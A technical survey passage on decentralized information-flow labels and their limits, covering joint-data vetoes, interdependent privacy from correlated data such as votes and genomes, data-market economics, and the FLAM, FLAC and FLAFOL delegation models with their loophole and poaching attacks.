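Every step follows the original rules. Myers and Liskov write that a principal who weakens only its own policies "may not endanger data that it does not own". This holds for the data's labels, since p cannot alter q's policy or copy y to a public place, but not for what people can infer once the sum is public.

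If p is allowed to see the sum, p can work out y immediately. The same result follows from how Magazinius and colleagues translate Myers and Liskov's labels into their own policies. Each owner hides only its own variable, so q's policy hides y but treats x as something the observer may already know. Once q lists x + y, its policy covers only pairs of memories that agree on both x and x + y, and therefore on y. By agreeing to release the sum, q has agreed to let those observers learn y, whether or not q realizes it.

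If q's policy also covered x, as in the earlier example, p could not publish x without q's consent, and y would stay secret. But this would give q a veto over a number that belonged to p alone before the two did anything together. If they publish the exact sum, either q accepts that p can expose y, or p gives up sole control of x.

Larger groups are safer, but only if most members keep their own numbers private. Suppose three friends publish their average salary, $50,000. Two of them earn $40,000 and $45,000. If those two compare notes, they can work out that the third earns $65,000. With a hundred contributors, it would take the other ninety-nine to expose one salary exactly. Myers and Liskov's medical study relied on large numbers in a similar way. (One person's data can also expose another's without any joint computation, if the two are correlated.)

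### The cost of unanimity

When every owner must consent, a single owner can block a result that all the others want. That owner might be holding out for payment, or might have stopped answering messages. A label records that an owner's data went into a result but not how much difference it made, so a patient whose record changes an average in the fifth decimal place has the same veto as everyone else.

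Joining data with another owner's data gives that owner a veto over releasing the result. If each owner independently approves a release with 95% probability, 20 owners will all approve it about 36% of the time, and 50 owners about 8% of the time.

Label creep can make a result require consent from people whose data did not affect it. An ordinary web server process in Asbestos would take on the tags of everyone it served, even if its reply to one user depended only on that user's data. Efstathopoulos and colleagues note that such a server would quickly become unable to respond to anyone. They introduced event processes, which keep each user's data separate within a single process and use about 1.5 pages of memory per user. This removes the unnecessary consent requirements, but a result that depends on many users' data still needs consent from all of them.

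A threshold such as two of three would prevent any one owner from blocking a release. However, owners have to agree to a threshold before it can help them. If A, B and C each contribute a secret, the join gives the result the formula A ∧ B ∧ C. Let T stand for the two-of-three formula. Under the release rule, a program with privileges P can change the label to T only if

P ∧ T ⟹ A ∧ B ∧ C.

The privileges A ∧ B are not enough, because A ∧ B ∧ T does not imply C, so all three owners must approve the move to a two-of-three rule. An owner who plans to hold out can refuse that too. If they adopt the rule, any two owners can publish a result that exposes the third. In Myers and Liskov's example, the bank's totaller avoids holdouts by getting authority from every customer in advance, so the customers also give up their vetoes.

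An owner can also change its mind partway through. Magazinius and colleagues describe three principals who agree to release the average of their data to one another. One of them might cheat by withdrawing its consent, or by releasing the average only to a level that the others can't read. To prevent this, the researchers suggest combining their system with required release, a policy Chong proposed in 2010 under which a principal that promises to release something must do so. This would also bind an honest owner like q, who might want to withdraw from publishing the sum after hearing that p is about to publish x.

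## 2009–2022: information about several people that one of them can release

A sum of two people's data carries both their policies, but if one person's data merely resembles another's, the other person has no policy on it. Suppose Alice and Bob, the married couple with the joint file, have voted in a referendum. To an outsider, each is as likely to have voted yes as no, but couples like them vote the same way 90% of the time. Alice's vote has the label {Alice: Alice} and Bob's has {Bob: Bob}. Alice removes her policy and publishes her vote.

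Beforehand, the outsider had one full bit of uncertainty about Bob's vote. Now the outsider can guess it with 90% confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Bob has lost about 0.53 bits of secrecy, even though no program read his vote, nobody used his authority, and his policy is unchanged.

0.53 is the mutual information between the two votes. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information is an average, so it is better suited to a channel that people use many times than to an adversary who sees a single output. Another measure compares the outsider's chance of guessing correctly before and after seeing the output. That chance rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, or log<sub>2</sub> 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits.

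### Why noninterference allows this

To test whether the program that publishes Alice's vote satisfies noninterference, we run it twice, changing Bob's vote between the runs and keeping Alice's the same. The program passes because the output is the same both times. But the outsider's guess depends on which pairs of votes are likely among couples, which a compiler cannot determine from the program alone. Goguen and Meseguer had deliberately excluded this kind of inference from their definition.

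Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, call the effect collateral leakage because it can expose a secret that the program never mentions. In their example, two users must each replace a one-letter password, chosen from A, B and C. One may pick any letter, including the old one, while the other must pick a different letter. An attacker looking over each user's shoulder then learns one letter that is not that user's new password, and so knows the same amount about both new passwords.

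Now suppose each user also has the old password on a second account and doesn't change it there. For the user who had to pick a different letter, the letter the attacker saw has a one-in-two chance of being the second account's password, up from one in three. For the other user, it reveals nothing about the second account. Two programs can therefore be equally secure by themselves but differ once we consider data outside them, so checking each program separately will not find the difference.

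### Friends and relatives

Many kinds of personal data are correlated in this way. In 2013, Biczók and Chia coined the term "interdependent privacy" for situations in which one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) collects the research. Much of it concerns friends, whose data are correlated because people tend to befriend others like themselves.

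In a 2006 study of about 67,000 users of the blogging site LiveJournal, He and colleagues found that data about a person's friends, and friends of friends, could raise the accuracy of guesses about that person from 70% to as much as 95%. The friendships were real, but the researchers made up the personal attributes, so the result partly reflects the correlation they assumed. Later studies used real attributes. Dey and colleagues inferred ages from the profiles of 1.7 million Facebook users in New York, and their estimates were within two years for more than 70% of the users. On Twitter, Zamal and colleagues could predict a user's age and political affiliation about as well from friends' data alone as from the user's own.

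Sarigol and colleagues used a million profiles from the social network Friendster to infer the sexual orientation of people who had not yet joined. A person without an account has no data in the system, so there is nothing to attach a policy to.

Correlation among relatives is stronger, because it comes from inheritance. At each position in the genome, a person has a pair of letters, one from each parent. If a child publishes a genome with A and G at some position, and the mother's published genome has two As there, the father must have at least one G. Humbert and other colleagues tested such inferences in 2013 on a Utah family of 17. Knowing the genomes of the father's parents, his wife and four of his children reduced an attacker's error in guessing his genome by around 90%. Few people have seven close relatives whose genomes are public, so this is an extreme case.

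It takes much less to identify someone. Distant relatives share stretches of DNA inherited from a common ancestor, and these stretches break up over the generations. Their number and length indicate how closely two people are related, even for relatives too distant for older forensic tests to find, according to *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy*, a review from August 2026. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Erlich, Shor and colleagues examined data from 1.28 million customers of genetic testing services and projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would turn up a third cousin or closer relative. They estimated that they could use family trees and basic demographic data to narrow an anonymous person's identity to one or two people, Science News reported in *Genealogy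 databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*. A database of about 3 million people could be enough to identify almost any American of European descent.

Police identified a suspect in the Golden State Killer case through distant relatives whose genomes were in the database GEDmatch. Each relative had released only their own genome, so owned labels would have permitted every release. *My sister's keeper?*, a 2008 study of what a genome reveals about siblings, raises the possibility of asking research volunteers to talk to particular family members first. That might work for siblings, but most people could not consult all their third cousins because they could not name them all.

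### Friends' profiles and address books

In other cases, the data is explicitly about someone else. Facebook used to let an app request information about the friends of anyone who installed it, and only the user had to consent. Biczók and Chia found that 518 of about 27,000 apps asked for friends' personal information. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that 148 of 1,305 apps did, and one student they interviewed objected that a user "does not own [his or her] friend's information". The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica later used these permissions to collect data on the friends of people who took its survey.

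Owned labels could have prevented that. Bob's birthday, which he entered in his own profile, would carry his policy, and an app running with Alice's authority could not send it anywhere his policy forbade. Facebook wrongly treated Alice's consent as covering Bob's data.

Relying on friends to be considerate does not seem to be enough to protect people's information. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (Harkous and Aberer, 2017) cites a model by Pu and Grossklags in which even rational users who care about their friends may adopt an invasive app. The paper also cites evidence that people value their own personal information significantly more than their friends'.

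Address books are harder for labels to handle, because Alice typed the entry about Bob herself. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues, in *Addressing the Address Books’ (Interdependent) Privacy Issues*, surveyed 463 users of online address books and then another 459. Individual entries rarely contained a birthday, photo or home address. But the provider sees everyone's entries, so it has a good chance of finding these details about any given person. The researchers argue that European data protection law gives the people listed a right to see this data under certain conditions, which Google Contacts meets. They sent requests to five popular services and could not exercise that right with any of them.

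Other recent work tries to catch such cases earlier. Liu and Biczók (2024) identified app permissions that let users share someone else's data, and proposed a filter for such sharing. Liu and Biczók (2025), in *Modeling interdependent privacy threats*, proposed a method that engineers can use to list the privacy risks that a system's users create for other people. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models protect other people's information.

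### Photos, and who gets a vote

A photo of three people has an obvious claim to three owners, but a social network usually gives control to the one who uploads it. Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci (2009), in *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks*, proposed letting the people in a photo bid on who should see it. Each co-owner states how much each setting is worth to them, in credits that they earn by posting photos and sharing ownership. The setting with the highest total wins. The system then taxes anyone whose bids changed the result, using a rule from economics called the Clarke tax. If v<sub>j</sub>(g) is co-owner j's bid for setting g, and g* is the winner, then co-owner i pays

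max<sub>g</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(g) − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(g*),

which is the amount that the others lose because i took part. Squicciarini and colleagues give an example with three co-owners, here named Alice, Bob and Carol.

| Co-owner | Owners only | Friends | Public | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Carol | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
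| Total | 4.5 | 7 | 6 | |

The photo goes to friends. The others' bids total 5.5 for "public" and 5 for "friends", so "public" would have won without Alice, and she pays the difference of 0.5 as a tax. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's bid affects their tax only by changing which setting wins.

Alice wanted only the owners to see the photo. Her friends will see it anyway, and she pays credits for having kept it from the public. If each co-owner had a separate policy in Myers and Liskov's sense, her refusal alone would have stopped the release. An auction avoids such vetoes by letting people who care more, or have more credits, override the others.

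Squicciarini and colleagues built the auction into a Facebook app, where computing the result took no more than about three milliseconds for up to 12 co-owners. They concede that users must be able to put a number on their preferences, which is a demanding requirement for everyday photos. The uploader also decides who counts as a co-owner, and the credits encourage generosity but don't require it.

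Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen (2013), in *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, doubted that ordinary users would understand the tax or choose sensible bids. They instead proposed a vote among four kinds of people: the owner of the page where an item appears, whoever posted it there, anyone tagged in it, and anyone who shares it further. Each specifies who may see the item and how sensitive it is. The system combines their answers, either automatically or by a rule the page's owner picks.

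They applied the same approach to friend lists. If Alice hides her list but Bob shows his, anyone can find their friendship on Bob's page. Owned labels can handle this case if the system treats each friendship as data belonging to both friends. Bob would then need the consent of each friend he lists, including Alice.

Hu and colleagues tested their app, MController, with 35 people recruited through Facebook and university mailing lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, average ratings for both likeability and sense of control were at most 0.25 for Facebook's own controls and at least 0.80 for MController. The researchers used the top of the confidence interval for Facebook and the bottom for their own app. But the participants had just watched a video explaining the idea behind MController, and the scores measure opinions, not whether fewer unwanted viewers saw the photos.

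People can also manipulate the vote. A group could tag themselves in a photo they don't appear in, rate it as harmless and outvote the people who do appear in it. Hu and colleagues let the owner check tags and exclude suspicious voters, which gives much of the power back to one person.

Some systems avoid the vote by letting each person control only their own part of the photo. Ilia and colleagues built one that blurs each person's face for viewers that person hasn't approved, and 77% of the 52 users they interviewed liked the approach. However, in a study with 271 participants, Li and colleagues found that blurring and pixelation do not hide people effectively, and that removing the person or substituting an avatar works better. Squicciarini and colleagues had ruled out altering photos because it makes them less valuable to everyone. More recently, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues built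 a chatbot, MediationBot, that collects consent and helps the people concerned discuss disagreements.

None of these methods would help Bob with the referendum, because Alice's vote does not show him, tag him or mention him.

### The falling price of a secret

Bob can still refuse to sell his own data, but refusing protects him less after others have disclosed theirs. Alice's announcement left him with 0.47 bits of secrecy. Suppose that two friends also publish their votes, and that each of the three published votes matches Bob's 90% of the time, independently of the others. An outsider who guesses that Bob voted with the majority of the three will be right 97% of the time, and Bob will have about 0.14 bits of secrecy left. He may well then disclose his vote to a company for a small payment.

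In *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020), an intermediary buys data about consumers' tastes and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. Part of each consumer's willingness to pay is common to everyone, so one person's data helps predict what others will pay. The intermediary has to compensate a consumer only for the harm her own disclosure does to her. It pays her nothing for what other people's data reveals about her, or for what hers reveals about them. As the number of consumers grows, each person's data adds less to what the intermediary can learn from everyone else's, and in the limit the intermediary captures the full value of the information.

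Sharing can also benefit consumers, who learn from other people's data how well a product will suit them. In this model, sharing harms consumers when their tastes are strongly correlated and each already knows her own well, because they then learn little while the producer learns a great deal. Removing names does not solve the problem of low payments. When consumers look alike beforehand, the intermediary prefers anonymous data, which lets the producer learn about overall demand but not set a separate price for each person.

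*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) also finds that disclosures by others lower the price of a person's data and lead to too much sharing. Competition between platforms doesn't correct this and can make people worse off. Closing the market would be an improvement under some conditions, though the paper also proposes a scheme in which people share data through a mediator.

Disclosing one person's record can harm or benefit others. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) considers a retailer that discloses a customer's record to an insurer. Each customer values an insurance policy at either 3 or 1. The insurer does best to charge 3 if it thinks the chance of the higher value is above one-third, and 1 otherwise. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob has the higher value, so it charges him 1. Then it sees Alice's record, raises its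 estimate for similar customers, including Bob, to 40%, and charges him 3. He either pays three times as much or goes without insurance, although he never dealt with the retailer. For another customer, the insurer's estimate might fall from 40% to 30%, and that customer would gain because the price would drop from 3 to 1.

Sun proposes letting each customer decide whether a seller may use someone else's record to set that customer's price. In the model, this works better than banning disclosure or leaving it unregulated, because customers block only the uses that would harm them. Bob could forbid the insurer to use Alice's record in setting his price, but he could not stop the record from leaving the retailer, and somebody would have to make sure that the insurer complied.

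### Limits on inference

A stricter approach is to limit what anyone can infer, whoever owns the data. Guarnieri and colleagues did this for databases in 2017. Their system models how the records depend on one another and what an attacker already believes. Before answering a query, it checks whether the answer would expose a secret. With 100,000 simulated patients and 100 secrets, each check took less than 0.3 seconds. But the system has to know the attacker's beliefs, and it controls only one database, so it can't stop Alice from telling people how she voted.

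Alice could also add noise to her announcement. If she flips her published vote with a probability of 25%, it matches Bob's only 70% of the time, and his loss drops from 0.53 bits to about 0.12, but her announcement is wrong one time in four. Because the two votes are correlated, any announcement that gives information about hers also gives some about his. To reveal nothing about Bob's vote, she would have to flip her published vote half the time, and the announcement would then reveal nothing about her own vote either.

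Differential privacy, the leading method for publishing statistics, adds enough noise that any one person's record makes little difference to the result. Humbert and colleagues note that this guarantee assumes the records are independent and can fail when they are correlated, as Kifer and Machanavajjhala showed in 2011. If Bob's whole family is in a genetic database, hiding his record's contribution does not hide what his relatives' records reveal about him.

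### Norms instead of owners

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, an approach she calls contextual integrity. As Humbert and colleagues summarize it, a norm has five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the principle under which it passes, such as confidentiality.

This can distinguish cases that are the same under an owned label. When a woman gives her genome to her doctor to diagnose an illness, the doctor learns something about her brother, but few people would object. Many would object if she sold the same file to her brother's life insurer, even though she owns the file and consents in both cases.

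The law already has some rules of this kind. *My sister's keeper?* discusses the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how employers and health insurers may use genetic information, including information inferred from relatives. The act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, so someone still has to decide which uses each rule covers.

Norms are also hard to turn into rules for a machine. A label check needs only the two labels and the links between principals. To check a norm, a system must know the setting and who the information is about, which is unclear for a genome because it concerns a whole family. People may also disagree about the norm, or have none yet for a new technology. And if the norm permits Alice to announce her own vote, as most people's would, it gives Bob no added protection.

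### What labels were meant to govern

A defender of owned labels can reply that Myers and Liskov aimed to control what programs do with data, not everything that people might conclude from it. No useful system could control all such conclusions. In the 1970s, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed as an ideal that access to a database should reveal nothing about an individual that one couldn't learn without it. Bordenabe and colleagues report that Dalenius later argued that this was infeasible. They credit Cynthia Dwork with showing why, which is that if two pieces of information have a known correlation, learning one may always reveal something about the other.

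The defender can add that labels shouldn't give Bob a policy on Alice's vote even if they could. Bob could then veto what Alice says about herself, and so could everyone else whose vote resembled hers. For genomes, thousands of distant relatives would have a veto, so nobody could release anything.

Labels do offer Bob some indirect protection. If Alice shares her genome with a laboratory under {Alice: Alice, laboratory}, the laboratory can't pass it on without her authority, so whatever the file reveals about Bob also stays there until she chooses to release it.

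This reply seems right about what any access rule can achieve, but it leaves Bob without a way to keep his own secret. Bordenabe and colleagues prove that he can at least calculate an upper bound on a program's collateral leakage, without knowing which other secret is at risk or how it is correlated with the data. For a program that publishes one yes-or-no answer, the bound is one bit, so the answer can at most double an outsider's chance of guessing any other secret. A published genome has around 3 billion positions, so the bound for its release is too loose to reassure a brother.

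## 2015–2025: how one principal's delegation exposes another's data

Alice could expose Bob's vote without his data moving, but the relabeling rule also permits steps that expose data as it moves. The rule depends on who acts for whom, and a data owner doesn't control all of those links. In Myers and Liskov's model, Bob alone decides who can act for him. *Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Liu and Myers, 2015) showed that Bob can use this freedom to expose data that other people own.

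### The delegation loophole

A company, Acme, gives its trade secrets the label {Acme: Emp}. The principal Emp represents Acme's employees, each of whom acts for Emp. Bob is an employee, so he can read the secrets. Acme is the only owner, so only Acme should be able to release them.

A competitor, Rival, persuades Bob to let it act for him. The acts-for relation is transitive, so Rival now acts for Emp too. Everyone who acts for Rival therefore also acts for Emp, so {Acme: Rival} counts as at least as restrictive as {Acme: Emp}, and the data may move from the second label to the first. Acme's own system will send the secrets to Rival, although nobody used Acme's authority to declassify them. Arden and colleagues call this the delegation loophole.

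Acme can't close the loophole by naming its employees one by one. Under the label {Acme: Bob, Carol}, Rival could still read the data because it acts for Bob.

Myers's proof that the relabeling rule is sound still holds, but it takes every link between principals as given. That is reasonable if every owner accepts every link, but Acme never accepted the link between Bob and Rival.

No label can prevent Bob from memorizing a trade secret and repeating it to Rival. The loophole is worse because it exposes everything that employees may read, including files Bob has never opened. It also removes the original labels' distinction between reading data and releasing it, since any reader an agent admits through it can admit others.

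The original model allowed delegations to change but did not treat the changes as a risk. Two later systems built on the model, SIF for web applications and Fabric for distributed computing, made this a practical problem by letting principals change their delegations while programs ran. Arden and colleagues consider Asbestos, HiStar and Flume vulnerable too, because processes in those systems can pass capabilities to one another. Hicks and colleagues had noticed in 2005 that delegation can in effect declassify data, but according to Arden and colleagues, earlier remedies still let attackers influence which flows a system allowed.

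### Poaching

Acme's client list also has the label {Acme: Emp}. Bob expects to lose his job, so he has a program copy the list into a file labeled {Acme: Bob}. He needs no permission for this, because the new label allows fewer people to read the data. Acme then dismisses Bob and revokes his right to act for Emp. He can no longer read the original list, but he can still read his copy. Arden and colleagues call this a poaching attack, and knew of no earlier work on it.

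Moving data to a more restrictive label can be unsafe, because whether one label is more restrictive than another depends on the delegation links in force. Before 2015, researchers generally assumed that such moves were always safe. While Bob works for Acme, the readers of {Acme: Bob} are a subset of the readers of {Acme: Emp}, so he can copy data from the second label to the first without Acme declassifying it. After his dismissal, he can no longer read data labeled {Acme: Emp}, and the same copy would require Acme to declassify the data. If he made the copy before he was dismissed, however, he can still read it.

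Myers and Liskov had set such withdrawals aside as rare, but in a company with ordinary staff turnover they are routine.

The two attacks need different remedies. In the loophole, Bob created a link that Acme had no reason to trust, so the system should check who vouches for each link it relies on. In poaching, Acme created the link itself but Bob decided when to use it, so the system also has to check who influenced the decision to relabel. Robust declassification already required this second check for declassifications, and Arden and colleagues extend it to any relabeling that depends on changeable links.

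### Leaks from asking who trusts whom

In a distributed system, no machine stores all the links, so programs have to query other machines about them. Suppose that when a patient's test is positive, and only then, a clinic's program queries a hospital's server about whether Dr. Lee acts for the cancer ward. Whoever runs the server can infer the test result from the query. This is a read channel, like the one through which Alice could have learned Bob's choice in the oblivious transfer program.

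The answer to an access request can leak information too. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* gives the example of a social network where only Bob's friends can see his photos and his friend list. Alice, who isn't a friend, asks to see a photo. If the network refuses, she learns that she isn't on the list. If she can also find out whom else the network would refuse, she can reconstruct the list.

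The network has no safe answer under this policy, so Bob has to relax it. Instead of making the list public, he can give each entry its own label, so that each person can learn whether they are on the list and only Bob's friends can see the other entries.

### Principals that are also labels

Arden and colleagues designed the Flow-Limited Authorization Model (FLAM) to deal with all these problems. The original model builds labels out of principals but keeps the two separate, whereas in FLAM every label is itself a principal.

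Each principal p has a read authority, p<sup>→</sup>, and a write authority, p<sup>←</sup>. Someone with p<sup>→</sup> can learn whatever p can learn, and someone with p<sup>←</sup> can influence whatever p can influence. Together they make up all of p's authority:

p = p<sup>→</sup> ∧ p<sup>←</sup>.

∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", as in Stefan and colleagues' formulas. Alice can let Bob read her data but not change it by delegating only Alice<sup>→</sup> to him.

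The rule for moving data then becomes a statement about authority. Data with label p may move to label q, written p ⊑ q, if and only if

q<sup>→</sup> ∧ p<sup>←</sup> ≽ p<sup>→</sup> ∧ q<sup>←</sup>.

This means that q must have the authority to read p's secrets, and p must have the authority to influence q's data.

FLAM keeps the concept of owners by using owned principals. Acme:Bob represents Bob, but Acme controls whom Acme:Bob trusts. Even if Bob lets Rival act for him, Rival can't act for Acme:Bob unless Acme allows it. The label (Acme:Emp)<sup>→</sup> works much like {Acme: Emp} in the original model.

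Delegations are also data, so they have their own labels. Bob's delegation to Rival might have the label Bob<sup>←</sup>, meaning that anyone may know about it but only Bob vouches for it. A dishonest machine could record that it acts for everybody and label that record with the highest integrity, but other machines will trust the record no more than they trust the machine that supplied it.

### Robust authorization

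Every question about trust in FLAM has a context:

H; c; pc; ℓ ⊢ p ≽ q.

This means that machine c can derive p ≽ q from the delegations in H. The query label pc describes who may have influenced the question and who may learn that c is asking it. The label ℓ limits which delegations c may use. Before consulting another machine, c must establish that the machine may learn of the question and is reliable enough to help answer it. It starts from the delegations it stores, so it never has to ask an untrusted machine whether that machine can be trusted.

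To decide whether data may move, FLAM uses a stricter kind of derivation, which Arden and colleagues call robust. It relies on the "voice" of a principal, written ∇(q), which is the write authority someone needs to speak for q. The voice of Acme<sup>→</sup>, for instance, is Acme<sup>←</sup>, since a person who can read Acme's secrets can't necessarily make decisions about them. Apart from conclusions that hold under any set of delegations, the basic rule lets c conclude p ≽ q robustly under three conditions:

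1. c can derive p ≽ q from delegations that have at least the integrity ∇(q).
2. ∇(p<sup>→</sup>) ≽ ∇(q<sup>→</sup>), so whoever speaks for p's secrets also speaks for q's.
3. pc ≽ ∇(q), so nobody without q's voice influenced the question.

Now suppose that Acme has given Bob read access to (Acme:Emp)<sup>→</sup> and vouches for that delegation, while Bob has let Rival act for him. FLAM gives these answers:

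| Question | Who influenced it | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Bob read employees' data? | anyone | yes | Acme vouches for his access |
| May the data move to Rival's label? | Acme only | no | this would rely on a delegation that only Bob vouches for |
| May the client list move to Bob's label? | Bob | no | Bob doesn't speak for Acme |
| May the client list move to Bob's label? | Acme only | no | Acme doesn't trust Bob to keep it secret |

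The first question is about access, so an ordinary derivation is enough. Bob can read the list under its current label, but he can't put it under a label he controls. The last answer is no even though Acme is asking, because Bob decides where data under his label may go. Acme would have to trust him to protect the list as well as to read it.

Some relabelings still need no one's permission. A result computed from Carol's and Acme's data, for example, can take on both restrictions, because this is safe whatever the delegations are.

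The main theorem, robust authorization, covers every conclusion that a machine c reaches this way, including ordinary ones about access. It guarantees that the label of each delegation c used permits that delegation to influence the conclusion. It also guarantees that every other machine involved was entitled to learn of the question and affect the answer, and that c was entitled to learn what those machines sent back.

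A second result, on poaching, is that if c concludes robustly that p ≽ q, then q's authority can be split into two parts, q<sub>s</sub> and q<sub>d</sub>, with q = q<sub>s</sub> ∧ q<sub>d</sub>. Principal p acts for q<sub>s</sub> under any set of delegations, and pc ≽ ∇(q<sub>d</sub>). Whoever influenced the question must therefore speak for any part of q's authority that depends on delegations. Bob doesn't speak for Acme, so a question he influenced can't move Acme's data in a way that would defeat a later revocation. Arden and colleagues checked both proofs with the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq).

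These results describe what machines can infer about trust, but not directly what an attacker can learn by watching a program run. Arden and colleagues left the connection to noninterference for future research.

### Delegations inside programs

FLAC, a small programming language based on FLAM, makes part of that connection. Arden and Myers introduced it in 2016, and *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2021) revised it and proved stronger results.

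In FLAC, a delegation is a value, like a number. A program can compute one from a password check or a membership list and pass it to other code. Anyone can create the value ⟨Rival ≽ Acme⟩, but it has no effect until a program uses it in an expression of the form

assume ⟨p ≽ q⟩ in e.

The compiler accepts this only if everyone who may have influenced the decision to run it speaks for q, and whoever speaks for p's secrets also speaks for q's. The delegation then applies only within e.

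Programs also declassify data this way. A function that releases one of Alice's secrets to Bob first assumes Bob<sup>←</sup> ≽ Alice<sup>←</sup>, then assumes Bob<sup>→</sup> ≽ Alice<sup>→</sup>, and then relabels the secret for Bob. If Bob could call this function whenever he liked, he could declassify all of Alice's secrets, so the compiler allows calls only from code that speaks for Alice. The loophole arose because delegation could release data without following the rules for declassification. FLAC makes declassification a form of delegation and applies the same rules to both.

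Delegations can be secret in FLAC too. If Alice doesn't want others to know that she trusts Bob, the compiler rejects any program that uses that delegation to send him data unless the program first declassifies the delegation to him. Otherwise he could infer the delegation from what he received. A similar leak occurs when Alice gives her friends a digital credential for viewing a photo on a hosting service. Each friend who uses the credential reveals the friendship to the service, even though the credential doesn't identify them as her friends.

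The 2016 proof contained an error. It had missed a case in which a minor delegation made further delegations possible. To correct this, Arden and colleagues define q − p as the smallest authority that p would have to gain to act for q. If p is a and q is a ∧ b, for example, and neither a nor b acts for the other, then q − p is b. They prove that if a program adds a delegation and p can then act for q for the first time,

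pc ≽ ∇(q − p).

So code that Bob influences can't make Rival act for Acme, even indirectly, unless Bob already speaks for the authority that Rival lacks.

With this correction, they proved noninterference for code that untrusted parties may influence, and robust declassification for code with higher integrity.

### A logic for more complicated policies

FLAM can express few policies beyond one principal trusting another. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* presents FLAFOL, a logic that also has the connectives and quantifiers of first-order logic, such as "or", "if" and "for all". Its basic statement is that a principal believes something at a certain label. For example, Bob might believe that Alice is his friend, at a label that only his friends can read.

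In one example, Alice has insurance cards from two companies and doesn't know which is valid. Bob, who prepares her hospital bill, has to decide which insurers may influence its contents. He knows that the first company reinsures the second, so the first may have to pay part of the bill in either case. FLAFOL lets him conclude that the first company may influence the bill without knowing which card is valid.

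A belief at label ℓ can pass from p to q only if p accepts that q may read data at ℓ and q accepts that p may influence data at ℓ. The two may disagree about which labels are more restrictive.

FLAFOL excludes one rule that seems natural but is unsafe. Suppose Alice and Cathy may read top secret documents, while Bob may read only secret ones, which he redacts for the public. If Alice can get any secret document redacted, the rule would let her treat redaction as something she knows how to do. She could then derive a redacted version of Cathy's top secret document, although Bob would have had to read the original to produce it.

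FLAFOL has its own noninterference theorem, which limits when one belief can affect another. The theorem is imprecise when a policy allows exceptions. For example, if a web server accepts inputs after removing any malicious code, the theorem treats everything the server believes at low integrity as a possible influence on its trusted data. The researchers checked all their theorems in Coq, with 18,384 lines of code. FLAFOL does not prevent leaks that occur while machines search for or check proofs, whereas FLAM controls these leaks with its query label.

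### Trusting someone with only half of the authority

Viaduct's semi-honest parties trust each other to follow a protocol but not to keep secrets. On a public blockchain, by contrast, everyone can see the data, but nobody trusts anyone else to follow the rules. Ren, Acay and Myers (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference*, call this one-sided trust asymmetric delegation. FLAM and FLAC could already express some forms of it but had no exact method for checking that programs using it satisfied nonmalleable information flow.

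Ren and colleagues use a simpler version of Viaduct's wealth comparison, in which Alice and Bob find out only which of them is richer. In the earlier version of Viaduct, the programmer had to include the assumption that they trust each other's integrity in the label of every host and variable. To add a third party, Chuck, the programmer had to edit all those labels, even in parts of the program that didn't involve him. In the new version, the programmer declares it once:

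assume Alice = Bob for integrity.

Adding Chuck takes two new lines and leaves the existing code unchanged.

The difficulty is that this declaration changes what the labels mean. The result of the comparison has the confidentiality Alice ∧ Bob, because it depends on both their secrets, and the integrity Alice ∨ Bob, because either of them could have influenced it. To release it safely, a program needs its integrity to be at least as strong as its confidentiality. Alice ∨ Bob looks weaker than Alice ∧ Bob, but for integrity Alice and Bob are now interchangeable:

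Alice ∨ Bob = Alice ∨ Alice = Alice = Alice ∧ Alice = Alice ∧ Bob.

The program may therefore release the result. Ren and colleagues give algorithms that always decide such questions correctly, and have built them into Viaduct.

They also give delegation a meaning in terms of attackers. An attacker controls some principals for confidentiality and some for integrity. If p acts for q, every attacker who controls p also controls q. Each new delegation rules out some possible attackers, so a program has fewer attacks to withstand and is more likely to pass. Ren and colleagues criticize FLAM's robust authorization for lacking such a meaning.

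But the conclusion that delegation makes programs easier to accept depends on the delegations being justified. If Bob could add "Rival acts for Bob" to the assumptions, the analysis would exclude attackers who control Rival but not Bob, the ones Acme should worry about. The 2025 method assumes fixed delegations that everyone accepts, so it doesn't replace FLAM's protection against the loophole or poaching.

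### Compared with the 1997 labels

FLAM protects owners from insiders and lets them revoke access reliably, but its check is much more complicated. In the original model, two labels and the list of links determine whether data may move. In FLAM, the result also depends on who vouches for each link, who influenced the query, and which other machines the system may consult, so a relabeling that looks harmless may fail because of who requested it.

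The check can also be slow, because a machine has to rule out every possible proof before it can answer no. Storing earlier failures saves time but can cause mistakes, because the search abandons some attempts only to avoid going in circles, and these might succeed later. The FLAM prototype records what would have to become true for each abandoned attempt to continue. Its developers used it to build a role-based access control system in which untrusted users can't discover the secret members of a role by asking questions.

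FLAM is also conceptually awkward because it treats "Alice's confidentiality and Bob's integrity" as a principal, although no person or machine corresponds to it. FLAFOL separates principals from labels again, partly for this reason.

The later models differ in how much of the original idea they keep:

| Model | Owners in the labels | Protection when delegations change | Secret delegations | Main uses described |
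|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | yes | no | no | Jif programs, including poker, e-mail and voting |
| FLAM | yes | yes | yes | role-based access control prototype |
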